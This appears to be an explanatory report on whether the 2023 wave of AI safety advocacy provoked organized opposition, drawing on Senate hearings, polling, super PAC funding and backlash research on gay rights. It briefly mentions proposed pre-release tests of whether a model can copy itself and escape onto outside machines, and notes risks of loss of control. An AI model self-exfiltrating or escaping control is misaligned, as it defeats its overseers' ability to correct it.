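# Whether the 2023 surge in AI safety advocacy provoked an organized counter-mobilization

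## The 2023 rise in AI risk advocacy and four explanations of the opposition

AI safety advocacy is the organized effort to persuade governments or the public that advanced AI poses catastrophic risks that call for rules or a slowdown. Until 2023, it mostly involved researchers, a few donors and the officials who would meet with them. Then, within about eight months, open letters, Senate testimony and an international summit brought the idea of an AI catastrophe to the attention of presidents and prime ministers.

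An organized opposition formed during the same period and the years after it. It has included an online movement for faster AI development, a campaign against a California bill, the revocation of a presidential order, and well-funded election committees. Such opposition is called counter-mobilization, which means building groups, funds, coalitions or campaigns to defeat another movement's aims, rather than only disagreeing or making hostile comments. People who follow AI policy disagree about whether the advocates provoked the opposition.

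### Before 2023

People who worried about AI catastrophe in the 2010s mostly wrote books and papers and trained others to do the same. Much of their early funding came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its main AI funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the philanthropy of Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants that pressed elite institutions to take the danger seriously. People who entered the field this way found jobs in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

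Advocates deliberately put very little of this effort into lobbying or public campaigns. Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, an essay advising the movement, traces this choice to an early decision by effective altruists to be an elite movement with little to offer the general public. He says the approach worked for a while because politicians in 2023 knew they did not understand AI and wanted someone to explain it. Safety advocates did so and added their own cautious recommendations. His main example is Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, who met prominent advocates repeatedly and then founded a government AI safety institute and called an international summit.

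### From the pause letter to Bletchley

The first big public move was an open letter from a nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree to one quickly. It also called for permanent measures: regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits, watermarks, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Institute added that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market.

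Business Insider counted 1,125 early signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks, signed on 29 March, as his institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The Future of Life Institute's page now lists 31,810 signatures.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the danger since the early 2000s, did not sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for Time magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that the letter asked for too little. He proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. His proposal included a register of every advanced chip sold and a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a system, which would be lowered over the years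 as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such training runs. A reporter raised the article at a White House press briefing within days.

On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for regulation of his own company. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he calls for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. He also calls for independent audits and for tests that a model must pass before release, for example on whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside machines.

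Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman which models the law should cover. Altman said the easiest method would be a compute threshold, which would impose a legal duty on models trained with more than a set amount of computation (later rules mention 10^26 operations). He would have preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as help create novel biological agents. Either way, he wanted the law to spare startups, individual researchers and the open-source community. That exemption concerns what are now called open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of such a model cannot recall it or monitor its use, so a legal duty to prevent misuse is a heavier burden on that developer than on a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

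Christina Montgomery of IBM, another witness, disagreed with most of this. She asked for rules on particular uses of AI, not on the technology itself. Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, had just compared AI to nuclear power plants, which require a license to build. When he asked whether there should be a new agency, Montgomery answered, "I don't think so," and he told her he could not understand her position. John Kennedy, also a Republican, was warier. He asked the witnesses to assume both that an uninformed Congress might rush into rules that hurt the technology and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone. The law firm Pillsbury listed Graham and three Democrats, Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, as senators who supported a federal AI agency.

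On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It proposed no rules. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported for the New York Times that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and notes that no leader of Meta had signed. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) pointed out the conspicuous absence of Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had won the same prize. The Los Angeles Times questioned the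 companies' motives from the first day, asking in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

A second Senate hearing, on 25 July, was more specific about the danger and the remedy. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108* records Amodei's testimony that AI systems might, in two to three years, fill in the missing steps that keep most people from making biological weapons. He asked for compulsory safety tests before release, some by outside experts, and Bengio asked for licenses. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chairman, said that a bipartisan consensus was forming around licensing, outside audits and limits on certain uses. He welcomed the promises that seven AI companies had just made at the White House as a start, but said they were "unspecific and unenforceable." Josh Hawley, the senior Republican,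 was just as keen to legislate, but for different reasons. He talked about workers, children, consumers, national security and the power of a few huge corporations. *The need for AGI regulation* (Glenn, 2023) recounts that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety practices, the day after the hearing. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time.

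In late October, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter supporting licensing. Before the month ended, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

The year's campaign reached its high point on 1 November at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a common statement. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through either misuse or loss of control. They committed to shared research and further meetings, but not to any particular law. They also wrote that governments should consider a "pro-innovation" approach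 and that national rules might differ. The UK Parliament later heard that Britain had gained the first government AI safety institute and a scientific report led by Bengio from the summit. Although almost nothing in the agreement was binding, it was a remarkable result for a movement that had done so little political work before.

### Who the advocates were

By the end of 2023, at least three kinds of people were making incompatible requests in the name of AI safety.

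Some advocates wanted to halt training of the most powerful new models, for at least six months in the Future of Life Institute's case and indefinitely in Yudkowsky's. Others accepted that such training would continue but wanted it accompanied by testing, audits, reports or licenses. Amodei's testimony is typical of this group. A third group worked on the problem inside AI companies, testing models and writing safety policies, and often preferred voluntary commitments. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer in 2026 that many in the movement risked being too close to the companies and too reluctant to support proposals that would hurt them.

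Individuals often crossed these lines. Bengio signed the pause letter and the extinction statement, then asked the Senate to require licenses. The Institute behind the pause letter was also asking for ordinary legislation by July, when Aguirre (2023) urged Congress to regulate immediately in *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI’* and named misuse, discrimination and disinformation as well as extinction.

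A separate group of researchers, who study bias, discrimination and labor problems in existing AI, also wanted rules but intensely disliked the pause letter. They thought it drew attention to speculative dangers and away from harms the industry was already causing. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) catalogue the quarrel between "ethics" and "safety" and argue that the two labels fit badly because the people under them overlap, disagree among themselves, and support many of the same policies.

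Opponents have seldom distinguished between members of the AI safety community. By April 2026, the Inquirer reports, super PACs with money from Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump were calling the whole community "doomers," a mostly pejorative name for people who think AI may well cause human extinction. (A super PAC is a US political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.) The super PACs accused the community of promoting regulation that would favor Anthropic. The accusation has some basis, since Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, both funded AI safety work and invested early in Anthropic. But it makes no sense against Yudkowsky, whose moratorium would have stopped Anthropic's training runs along with everyone else's.

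### The opposition's main steps

- 2022: Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that holds that AI and other technology should advance as fast as possible, begins online.
- 2024: Technology companies and investors campaign against SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, and the governor vetoes it.
- 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's AI order on his return to office.
- 2025: Vice President Vance, at the Paris summit that succeeded Bletchley, disavows safety as the theme of such meetings.
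- 2025: Republicans in Congress try, and fail, to pass federal preemption, a rule that would bar states from making their own AI laws.
- 2025: Leading the Future, a super PAC with money from AI investors and executives, forms.
- 2026: David Sacks, until recently the White House's chief adviser on AI, starts a super PAC of his own.
- November 2026: US midterm elections, the first national vote since these committees formed.

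### Four explanations

The **alarm** explanation is that people heard talk of extinction and airstrikes, found it extreme or frightening, and organized against whoever was talking. Some of Yudkowsky's allies feared such a reaction at the time. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a discussion of his article on the Effective Altruism Forum, one member expected it to alienate people and damage the movement's credibility with those who wanted to use AI for good. Another replied that extreme positions often win support for moderate ones. A third sent the article to four friends outside the movement. One of them concluded that AI development should slow down drastically, while another agreed about safeguards but found the piece overwrought. Four friends of one forum member are weak evidence of how readers generally reacted, and nobody in the discussion had evidence on the harder question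 of whether alienated readers go on to found organizations.

The **proposal** explanation is that opposition came from groups that a particular rule would have hurt, such as open-weight developers who would have had to answer for models they no longer controlled. A company can ignore warnings about AI and still lobby against a licensing rule. IBM's testimony in May 2023 fits this explanation reasonably well. Montgomery called AI a transformative technology and agreed that it needed rules, but she objected to one kind of rule and one kind of agency. She did not accuse anyone of alarmism. Stating a preference at a hearing does not amount to a counter-mobilization, though, so her testimony only suggests where later opposition might start.

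Under the **commercial** explanation, the advocates hardly matter. AI became extremely valuable, and an industry with that much to lose would have fought any costly rule, whoever proposed it. This is hard to reconcile with 2023, when the heads of the leading labs went to Washington and asked for regulation. A defender can answer that they expected to shape the rules, that licenses would burden smaller rivals more, or that the stakes were still low. OpenAI is an important case. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators in 2023 that he would be enthusiastic about a licensing agency, but three years later the Inquirer listed the company among the backers of super PACs that seek to minimize restrictions on the industry. The warnings about AI risk cannot easily explain that change, since Altman had signed one of them.

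The **partisan** explanation is that AI rules became identified with one party, and the other party reversed them. At the time of the 2023 hearings, there was hardly any party line on AI. Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, described the July session as showing "bipartisan unanimity" on the need to regulate. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, warned at that session that without quick action the issue could "decay into not just partisanship but inaction." Leicht believes that something like this happened. He writes that AI safety had by then come to be seen as Biden-era technology regulation, and that a Republican's first reaction to a safety proposal was to recall that Democrats had wanted the same thing a year earlier. He adds that Democrats did little to defend it, so the policy was hurt by its association with them but didn't get their protection.

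The four explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | When opposition forms | Whom opponents name | Which rules they fight | What would calm them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Soon after the loudest warnings, before any bill exists | The people who talk about extinction | Pauses, and anything with an extinction rationale | Softer language, or different spokespeople |
| Proposal | When a rule with legal force is on the table | The rule's sponsors and drafters | Licenses, compute thresholds, duties on open-weight developers | Amendments and exemptions |
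| Commercial | As investment and revenue grow, whatever advocates do | Anyone behind a costly rule, including child-safety or labor groups | All costly rules, with or without a link to catastrophe | Cheap rules, or one federal law in place of many state laws |
| Partisan | After one party adopts the rules, and above all when power changes hands | The other party and its officials | Whatever the other party enacted | Sponsors from both parties |

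Timing is the weakest of these tests. The warnings, the draft laws, the money in AI and the party conflict all grew together between 2023 and 2025, so opposition that appears in 2024 is consistent with nearly every explanation. The names that opponents use are not much better as evidence. A lobbyist who objects to the cost of a rule may still find it useful to call its sponsor a doomer, which reveals his tactics but very little about his motive. Cases in which only one thing changes are more informative. Examples include a bill that meets the same resistance after losing its harshest provisions, a rule that the industry fights even though nobody ever justified it by extinction, and a Republican bill with the same content as a Democratic one.

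The explanations probably combine. Alarm may have put AI on the legislative agenda, and a bill may then have given some companies a reason to organize. Growing revenue would have paid for their campaign, and a change of president would have given it power over federal policy. If so, the advocates did provoke the opposition, in the sense that it would have started later without them, but gentler advocacy might not have prevented it.

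## Public backlash and organized opposition

In American news reports of 2026, "AI backlash" usually means public anger at AI itself, especially at the data centers that run it. If anything, that anger helps AI safety advocates. Whether the advocates also provoked a backlash against themselves depends on which kinds of resistance count as backlash.

### Disagreement, lobbying, backlash and counter-mobilization

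The mildest kind of opposition is disagreement, such as Christina Montgomery's Senate testimony against creating an AI agency. In ordinary lobbying, a company or trade association uses its existing staff and contacts to change or stop a rule that affects its business, then moves on to the next rule.

Counter-mobilization differs from lobbying in that opponents create new organizations for the fight. The super PAC network Leading the Future is a fairly clear example. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that the network launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose the others. It is not purely a response to AI safety advocacy, however, since it would presumably also fight costly AI rules unrelated to catastrophic risk.

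The clearest definition of opinion backlash comes from research on gay rights by the political scientist Benjamin Bishin and his coauthors Thomas Hayes, Matthew Incantalupo and Charles Anthony Smith. Their 2015 paper, *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, defines it as "a large, negative, and enduring shift in opinion against a policy or group" in response to an event that threatens the status quo. Neither a two-point dip nor a month of bad polls would count. In *Elite Mobilization* (2020), they add that the public has to start it. If the leaders of organizations raise money and rouse people who already agreed with them, that is counter-mobilization rather than backlash, however angry those people sound.

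An opinion backlash would mean that advocates had made the public harder to persuade, perhaps for years, and that they might have done better to say less. Organized opposition, by contrast, can block a law without changing what most people think. It can even help the movement it attacks, because a common enemy gives quarreling groups a reason to work together. NDTV Profit (2026) reports a similar effect in AI politics, where Leading the Future's role in defeating a New York candidate mobilized safety advocates.

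### Three conditions for a countermovement

In *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* (1996), the sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg gave three conditions for a movement to provoke organized opposition. The movement has to show signs of success, its goals have to threaten some group's interests, and that group has to be able to find political allies.

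In 2022, AI safety met none of these conditions to any great extent. The movement had money and researchers but very little influence on legislation, so companies had little to fear from it and politicians had no reason to take a side. Effective accelerationism nevertheless began that year, but at first it was mostly an online argument, with no AI safety law to defeat. Until people began to build organizations and campaigns around its ideas, it was probably a disagreement rather than a countermovement.

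In 2023, President Biden signed his executive order on AI, and the British government's new institute hired technical staff from leading labs. Transformer credits both to the AI safety movement's quiet work inside governments. Any harm to others' interests was still mostly in the future. The licensing that Sam Altman and Yoshua Bengio requested would have been hard on open-weight developers, but it was not close to becoming law. Opponents of regulation also had few allies, at least at the Senate hearings, where the leading members of both parties wanted rules.

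All three conditions held in 2024. The European Union passed its AI Act, which included testing and transparency requirements that safety advocates had championed. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have placed legal duties on particular companies, but its opponents had an ally in the Democratic governor, who vetoed it. Nationally, if Anton Leicht's account is right, Republicans were coming to see AI safety as part of Biden's technology policy. Partisanship alone doesn't easily explain the California veto, however, since the governor belonged to Biden's party.

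The conditions fit this sequence well, but almost any movement with a serious bill would meet them, and someone who knows the outcome can always pick an earlier sign of success as the starting point. The conditions also cannot distinguish the proposal explanation from the commercial one, because both involve a threatened interest. They are some evidence against the alarm explanation, since none of them concerns tone. By Meyer and Staggenborg's reasoning, soft-spoken advocates who came equally close to passing the same bill would have met much the same opponents.

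Voters' fear of a movement can also come largely from its opponents. *Movement-Countermovement Dynamics and Mobilizing the Electorate* (2018), a study of Senate elections, argues that protest makes a movement look capable of winning, and that opposing voters turn out when countermovement organizations describe its victory as a threat to them. A voter with no stake in compute thresholds may come to oppose them after a campaign tells him they will end the country's lead in AI.

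### The search for a backlash against gay rights

As American courts considered same-sex marriage, people on both sides warned that a ruling in its favor could infuriate the public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a liberal Supreme Court justice, shared this concern. Their reasoning resembles the alarm explanation, which holds that a movement turns people against it by going too far, too fast.

Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash*. They recruited 2,402 people over twelve days through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The survey took place in early June 2013, according to UCI News' *Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash*. Each participant answered background questions and then read one invented news story, assigned at random. The story was about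 a court legalizing gay marriage in Oregon, the state legislature legalizing it, a gay pride parade or, for the control group, gun control.

The researchers then asked participants how warmly they felt toward gays and lesbians, whether they supported same-sex marriage, and how important the issue was to them. People who had just read about a gay rights victory were no more hostile than people who had read about guns, so the study found no sign of a backlash. The result was the same among evangelical Christians and people who favor social hierarchies, the groups that earlier research had identified as most likely to react with hostility.

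Invented stories may be too weak to anger anyone, so the researchers also used a real event. On 26 June 2013, the Supreme Court struck down part of the federal Defense of Marriage Act and, in another case, cleared the way for same-sex marriage in California. In the following days, they gave the control story and the same questions to a new sample. They found no difference from the earlier answers in support for gay marriage, strength of feeling or warmth.

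An experiment that lasts a few minutes cannot detect a change that takes months, and people who do paid tasks online do not represent the whole country. Bishin and colleagues checked large national surveys to answer such objections and concluded that neither the choice of sample nor an earlier backlash that had already ended could explain their result. Other researchers did find drops in support. The 2020 article cites studies in which the public became less willing to say that homosexual relations should be legal after the Supreme Court's decisions in *Bowers v. Hardwick* and *Lawrence v. Texas*. Bishin's team replies that such changes often fade or go in different directions in different groups.

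If the public did not turn against gay rights, the fierce opposition to them needs another explanation. Bishin and colleagues attribute much of it to elites, by which they mean organization leaders, large donors, strategists and pastors who already opposed gay rights. Their test case is Iowa, whose Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage in April 2009. In November 2010, voters removed all three justices on the ballot, the first such defeats in 48 years of these elections. National news outlets called it a backlash.

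The funding of the campaign against the three justices suggests that it was not a broad public revolt, which should draw many small gifts from local people. The campaign raised $990,851 in six contributions, and only about 1 percent of the money came from inside Iowa. In the governor's race on the same ballot, the challenger Terry Branstad had 13,995 donors who gave $630 on average, and three-quarters of his money came from within the state. The campaign against the justices also did not start until August 2010, sixteen months after the ruling, when a defeated candidate for governor launched it.

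The question about the justices was on the back of the ballot, where many people miss it or ignore it. In 2002, 405,160 fewer people voted on Justice Michael Streit than for governor. The gap fell to 149,115 in 2010, after advertisements and automated calls had told religious conservatives to turn the ballot over. Across Iowa's 99 counties, the gap shrank most where evangelicals were numerous, while a rise in overall turnout made no clear difference. A panel study that began before the ruling found that support for gay marriage rose from 26.8 percent to 28.7 percent, and then to about 36 percent by March 2011.

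The Iowa evidence is less decisive than the experiments. Evangelicals who were furious without prompting from elites would also have turned the ballot over. Organizers also had little need to change minds, since only about 27 percent of Iowans agreed with the ruling. The researchers admit that definitive tests between mass backlash and elite mobilization are hard to find. They nevertheless extended the argument in a book, *Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights* (2021), which attributes the supposed public backlash mostly to elites.

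### How far the comparison carries over to AI

The Iowa case is a good reason not to infer public anger from a well-funded campaign. The donor test is easy to apply to AI but not very informative. NDTV Profit reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave Leading the Future $25 million. But Dario Amodei of Anthropic also helped to fund Public First, the political group on the other side. Super PACs exist to collect large gifts, so concentrated money mainly shows that both campaigns used super PACs.

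Gay rights advocates also faced an established opposition, which religious conservatives had been building since the 1970s with churches, broadcasters and mailing lists, and which looked for occasions to act. AI safety advocates faced no equivalent. Technology companies had lobbyists, but someone still had to create organizations that specialized in fighting AI rules. It is therefore more plausible that advocates provoked a counter-mobilization over AI than over gay rights, at least in the limited sense that the AI safety advocates' success gave people a reason to start organizing.

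Public opinion also differed between the two cases. Most Americans had firm views on homosexuality by 2013, and firm views are hard to change. AI was much newer to them. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 51 percent of adults still did not use chatbots in February 2026. People with unsettled opinions may react more strongly to a frightening message and may follow their party's leaders more readily. Bishin's team cites research in which attitudes toward transgender people changed as party leaders divided over the subject. The failure to find a backlash over same-sex marriage is therefore only weak evidence that there was none over AI.

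Advocates of AI rules should be especially careful with the study's practical advice that gay rights groups need not delay out of fear of the public's reaction. Gay rights advanced mainly through courts, whose rulings can survive organized opposition, though three Iowa justices lost their seats over theirs. A bill, however, needs votes from legislators while opponents are lobbying them.

### What Americans have thought of AI since 2021

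The longest consistent series comes from Pew Research Center, which surveys a panel that it recruits by random sampling of home addresses. It asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. Respondents choose between more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, and equally concerned and excited. Pew Research Center (2026) gives these results:

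| Survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The only big change came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the concerned share rose by 14 points. Those months included the pause letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky's article about airstrikes, the extinction statement and the first Senate hearings. ChatGPT was also spreading at the time, so these figures can't establish how much the warnings contributed. But opinion moved toward the advocates' view. A backlash in public opinion should then have produced a large fall in concern, but the share stayed between 50 and 52 percent in the next three surveys. The 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and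 a margin of error of 1.8 points, so changes within that range mean very little.

Concern about AI changed in opposite directions in the two parties, which is not visible in the overall figure. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats, including independents who lean toward each party, were more concerned than excited in a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. The Republican figure was 9 points lower than in 2023, so it must have been about 59 percent then, while the Democratic figure had risen from 46 percent.

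The decline in Republican concern is the closest these surveys come to showing a backlash in public opinion, but its timing does not fit well with the idea that warnings about AI caused it. Republicans were more worried than Democrats in August 2023, about two months after the extinction statement and four after the airstrikes article. Their concern fell later, in a period that included Biden's order, the fight over SB 1047 and President Trump's return to office. Republican voters may have followed leaders who had begun to praise AI and attack its regulation, as research on elite cues would predict, but two surveys two years apart cannot prove this. Even after the decline, half of Republicans were still more concerned than excited about AI.

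People have not grown much fonder of AI as they have become more familiar with it. According to Pew, the share of Americans who use ChatGPT has more than doubled since 2023, while concern about AI has stayed the same. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from March, found that AI use was rising while opinions of it worsened. Seven in ten respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

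In November 2025, half of the 1,005 registered voters in the Fox News poll *How do voters feel about AI?* called AI good for their daily life, but only 37 percent called it good for society. Republicans were somewhat more positive than Democrats. In NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 midterm elections, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. CBS News's exit poll (2026) also found that more voters saw AI as harmful than as helpful. The difference between the 2025 and 2026 results does not measure a trend, because Fox surveyed registered voters and the exit polls covered people who voted.

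### Support for rules and belief in extinction

A person's opinion of AI does not determine whether they want the government to regulate it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asks whether the government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In June and July 2026, 68 percent of 1,320 respondents chose "too little" and 8 percent chose "too much" (*AI W38 Topline*, 2026), compared with 65 and 8 percent in February and March.

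Eighty percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Republican figure was 53 percent in the earlier survey, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since each sample had just over 500 Republicans. Among people who use AI heavily, 63 percent agreed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) breaks down the earlier survey by attitude toward AI. More regulation was favored by 83 percent of those who felt very negative about AI and 43 percent of those who felt very positive, though only 84 respondents were in the very positive group.

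These two surveys begin too late to show whether support for regulation fell after 2023. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has polled people in Britain over a longer period. Transformer reports that 72 percent of the institute's respondents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2023. This is the opposite of a backlash in the country that hosted the Bletchley summit, though feeling more comfortable with AI under a law is not quite the same as demanding one.

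None of these questions is about extinction. A person who expects AI to take her job and a person who expects it to kill everyone can both say that it will harm society and that the government has done too little, so the answers do not show that the public shares the advocates' main fear. They also do not measure what people think of the advocates, since someone can support testing AI models but dislike the people who demand it.

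Polls that a campaign pays for deserve extra caution because the sponsor chooses the wording. The AI Policy Institute, which favors AI regulation, commissions such polls, and both sides of the SB 1047 fight used polls to argue their case.

It is harder to tell whether talk of extinction loses advocates support they would otherwise have had, because national trends have no control group. Concern might have reached 60 percent in 2023 without Yudkowsky's article, or stayed near 40 percent without any of the public warnings. Neither the gay-rights experiments nor the surveys of opinion on AI settle the question, but an experiment like the one about Oregon could help answer it. Some participants would read a warning about extinction, some a demand for a pause, some an argument for the same rule that mentions only fraud or job losses, and others an unrelated story. The researchers would then ask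 about one specific rule, and ask again several weeks later.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, told Transformer that radicals can raise the profile of a whole cause or tarnish everyone in it. Her example of the first is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand home insulation. The public disliked the tactics, but her organization credits the protests with making insulation a prominent issue and helping more moderate groups win changes in policy. Moderates might not get the same benefit from radicals who demand a pause in AI training, because a pause would threaten some of the richest companies in the world, while insulation threatens hardly anyone.

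Some American politicians have used warnings about AI to criticize the technology industry. Jon Ossoff, who had questioned Altman at the 2023 hearing, won reelection in November 2026 and used his victory speech to attack technology executives who build bunkers while warning that their own product risks human extinction. He apparently did not consider the subject a political liability.

### How much voters care

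One serious objection is that the people in all these majorities may not care much about AI. If few people base their votes on it, a legislator can ignore what most people want and listen to the companies and donors who care a great deal.

The exit polls give this objection some support. NBC asked voters to choose the most important issue facing the country from six answers. According to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026), 39 percent chose the economy, 33 percent the state of democracy, 14 percent immigration, 8 percent health care, 4 percent foreign policy and 3 percent crime. AI was not on the list, so the poll cannot show where voters would have ranked it, only that the news organizations did not consider it one of the six leading issues.

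Data centers provide a better comparison. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters called them a major factor in their vote. That is a lot for an issue few people had heard of some years earlier, but roughly nine in ten voters said the same of government corruption and of the cost of living. In a separate survey, the AP Voter Poll, more than half called corruption "crucial" to their vote for Congress, according to Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026).

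Opposition to data centers rose from 49 percent in an Annenberg poll early in 2026 to 61 percent in the summer, according to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Gallup found that 71 percent opposed building one in their area, according to a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* (2026). The opposition crosses party lines, and CBS found that most Republican voters shared it even as they voted for Republican candidates.

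Opposition to data centers is a poor measure of support for AI safety. Earlier CBS polling linked the opposition to worries about the environment and local resources. Dozens of cities voted in November to restrict data centers. Twenty-one of the successful measures were in Ohio, and they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions against reading too much into those votes. Cato, a libertarian think tank, is unsympathetic to AI regulation, but its point is fair, because a politician can please these voters by opposing a data center without taking a position on testing frontier models.

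Research on other causes also suggests that a committed minority can beat a majority that cares less. In the Iowa panel, 55 percent of evangelicals, the group the campaign set out to reach, called gay marriage a very important issue or the most important one, against about 25 percent of everyone else. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, a comparison of 26 gun control groups and 29 gun rights groups, found that both sides grew during policy fights and after shocking events. The gun rights groups kept growing for longer because their income was steadier. Public concern about AI may likewise depend on the latest hack or accident, while AI companies have steady revenue. The comparison is imperfect because AI safety also has rich donors.

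Just after the midterms, Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser at the progressive group Groundwork Collective, told reporters he believed members of Congress would be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of the industry's money. Jacquez wants more regulation, and he was describing a Congress that had not yet met. Even if he is right about their fears, opponents of a federal AI law have a procedural advantage, because a bill must pass both chambers and avoid a veto, and they can block it at any one of those stages.

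## The "doomer" label and the accelerationist movement

Opponents of AI rules often call their adversaries "doomers." The word is older than the argument about AI, and in each of its earlier senses it meant a fatalist. By 2008, online communities used it for people who expected oil production to peak and society to collapse soon afterward. Ten years later, users of the forum 4chan drew the Doomer as a cartoon of a man in his twenties who had given up, and by 2019 commentators were applying the word to people who thought it was too late to prevent a climate catastrophe.

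That meaning fits AI safety advocates badly, since someone who asks Congress to license AI companies must think Congress can still help. But their own slang made the label easy to apply, because many of them call their estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity their "p(doom)." Dodds reports in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* that many AI developers raised theirs after ChatGPT came out.

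"Doomer" is a rude but reasonably accurate name for people who expect extinction from AI. It became a political category when opponents applied it to people with quite different worries and accused doomers of making their living from fear or wanting to shut out business rivals. All of this already appeared in a single essay from June 2023.

### Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen, a cofounder of Netscape and of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published his essay on AI on 6 June, a week after the extinction statement (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*). He told the podcast host Ben Thompson that he felt compelled to write it because the world had gone hysterical over AI, according to AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023). This is good evidence for the alarm explanation,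 because one of the most influential opponents of AI rules says the warnings made him speak up, and he did so before there was an AI safety bill to fight. However, Altman had already proposed licensing to the Senate three weeks earlier, and Andreessen also attacks that idea in the essay.

Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, predicts that AI will give every child a tutor and every scientist a collaborator, and will raise productivity and wages. He calls its spread a moral obligation. He thinks the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity is a category error, because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, without the drives that evolution gave animals. He also complains that believers in this danger never name a test that could prove them wrong. This complaint is stronger than the category-error argument, because a program can pursue an objective harmfully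 without being alive, but legislators can reasonably ask what evidence would show that a danger is near.

He agrees with one common warning, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. Dario Amodei gave the Senate a similar warning seven weeks later, in testimony about biological weapons. Their disagreement was more about the remedy than the name-calling suggests.

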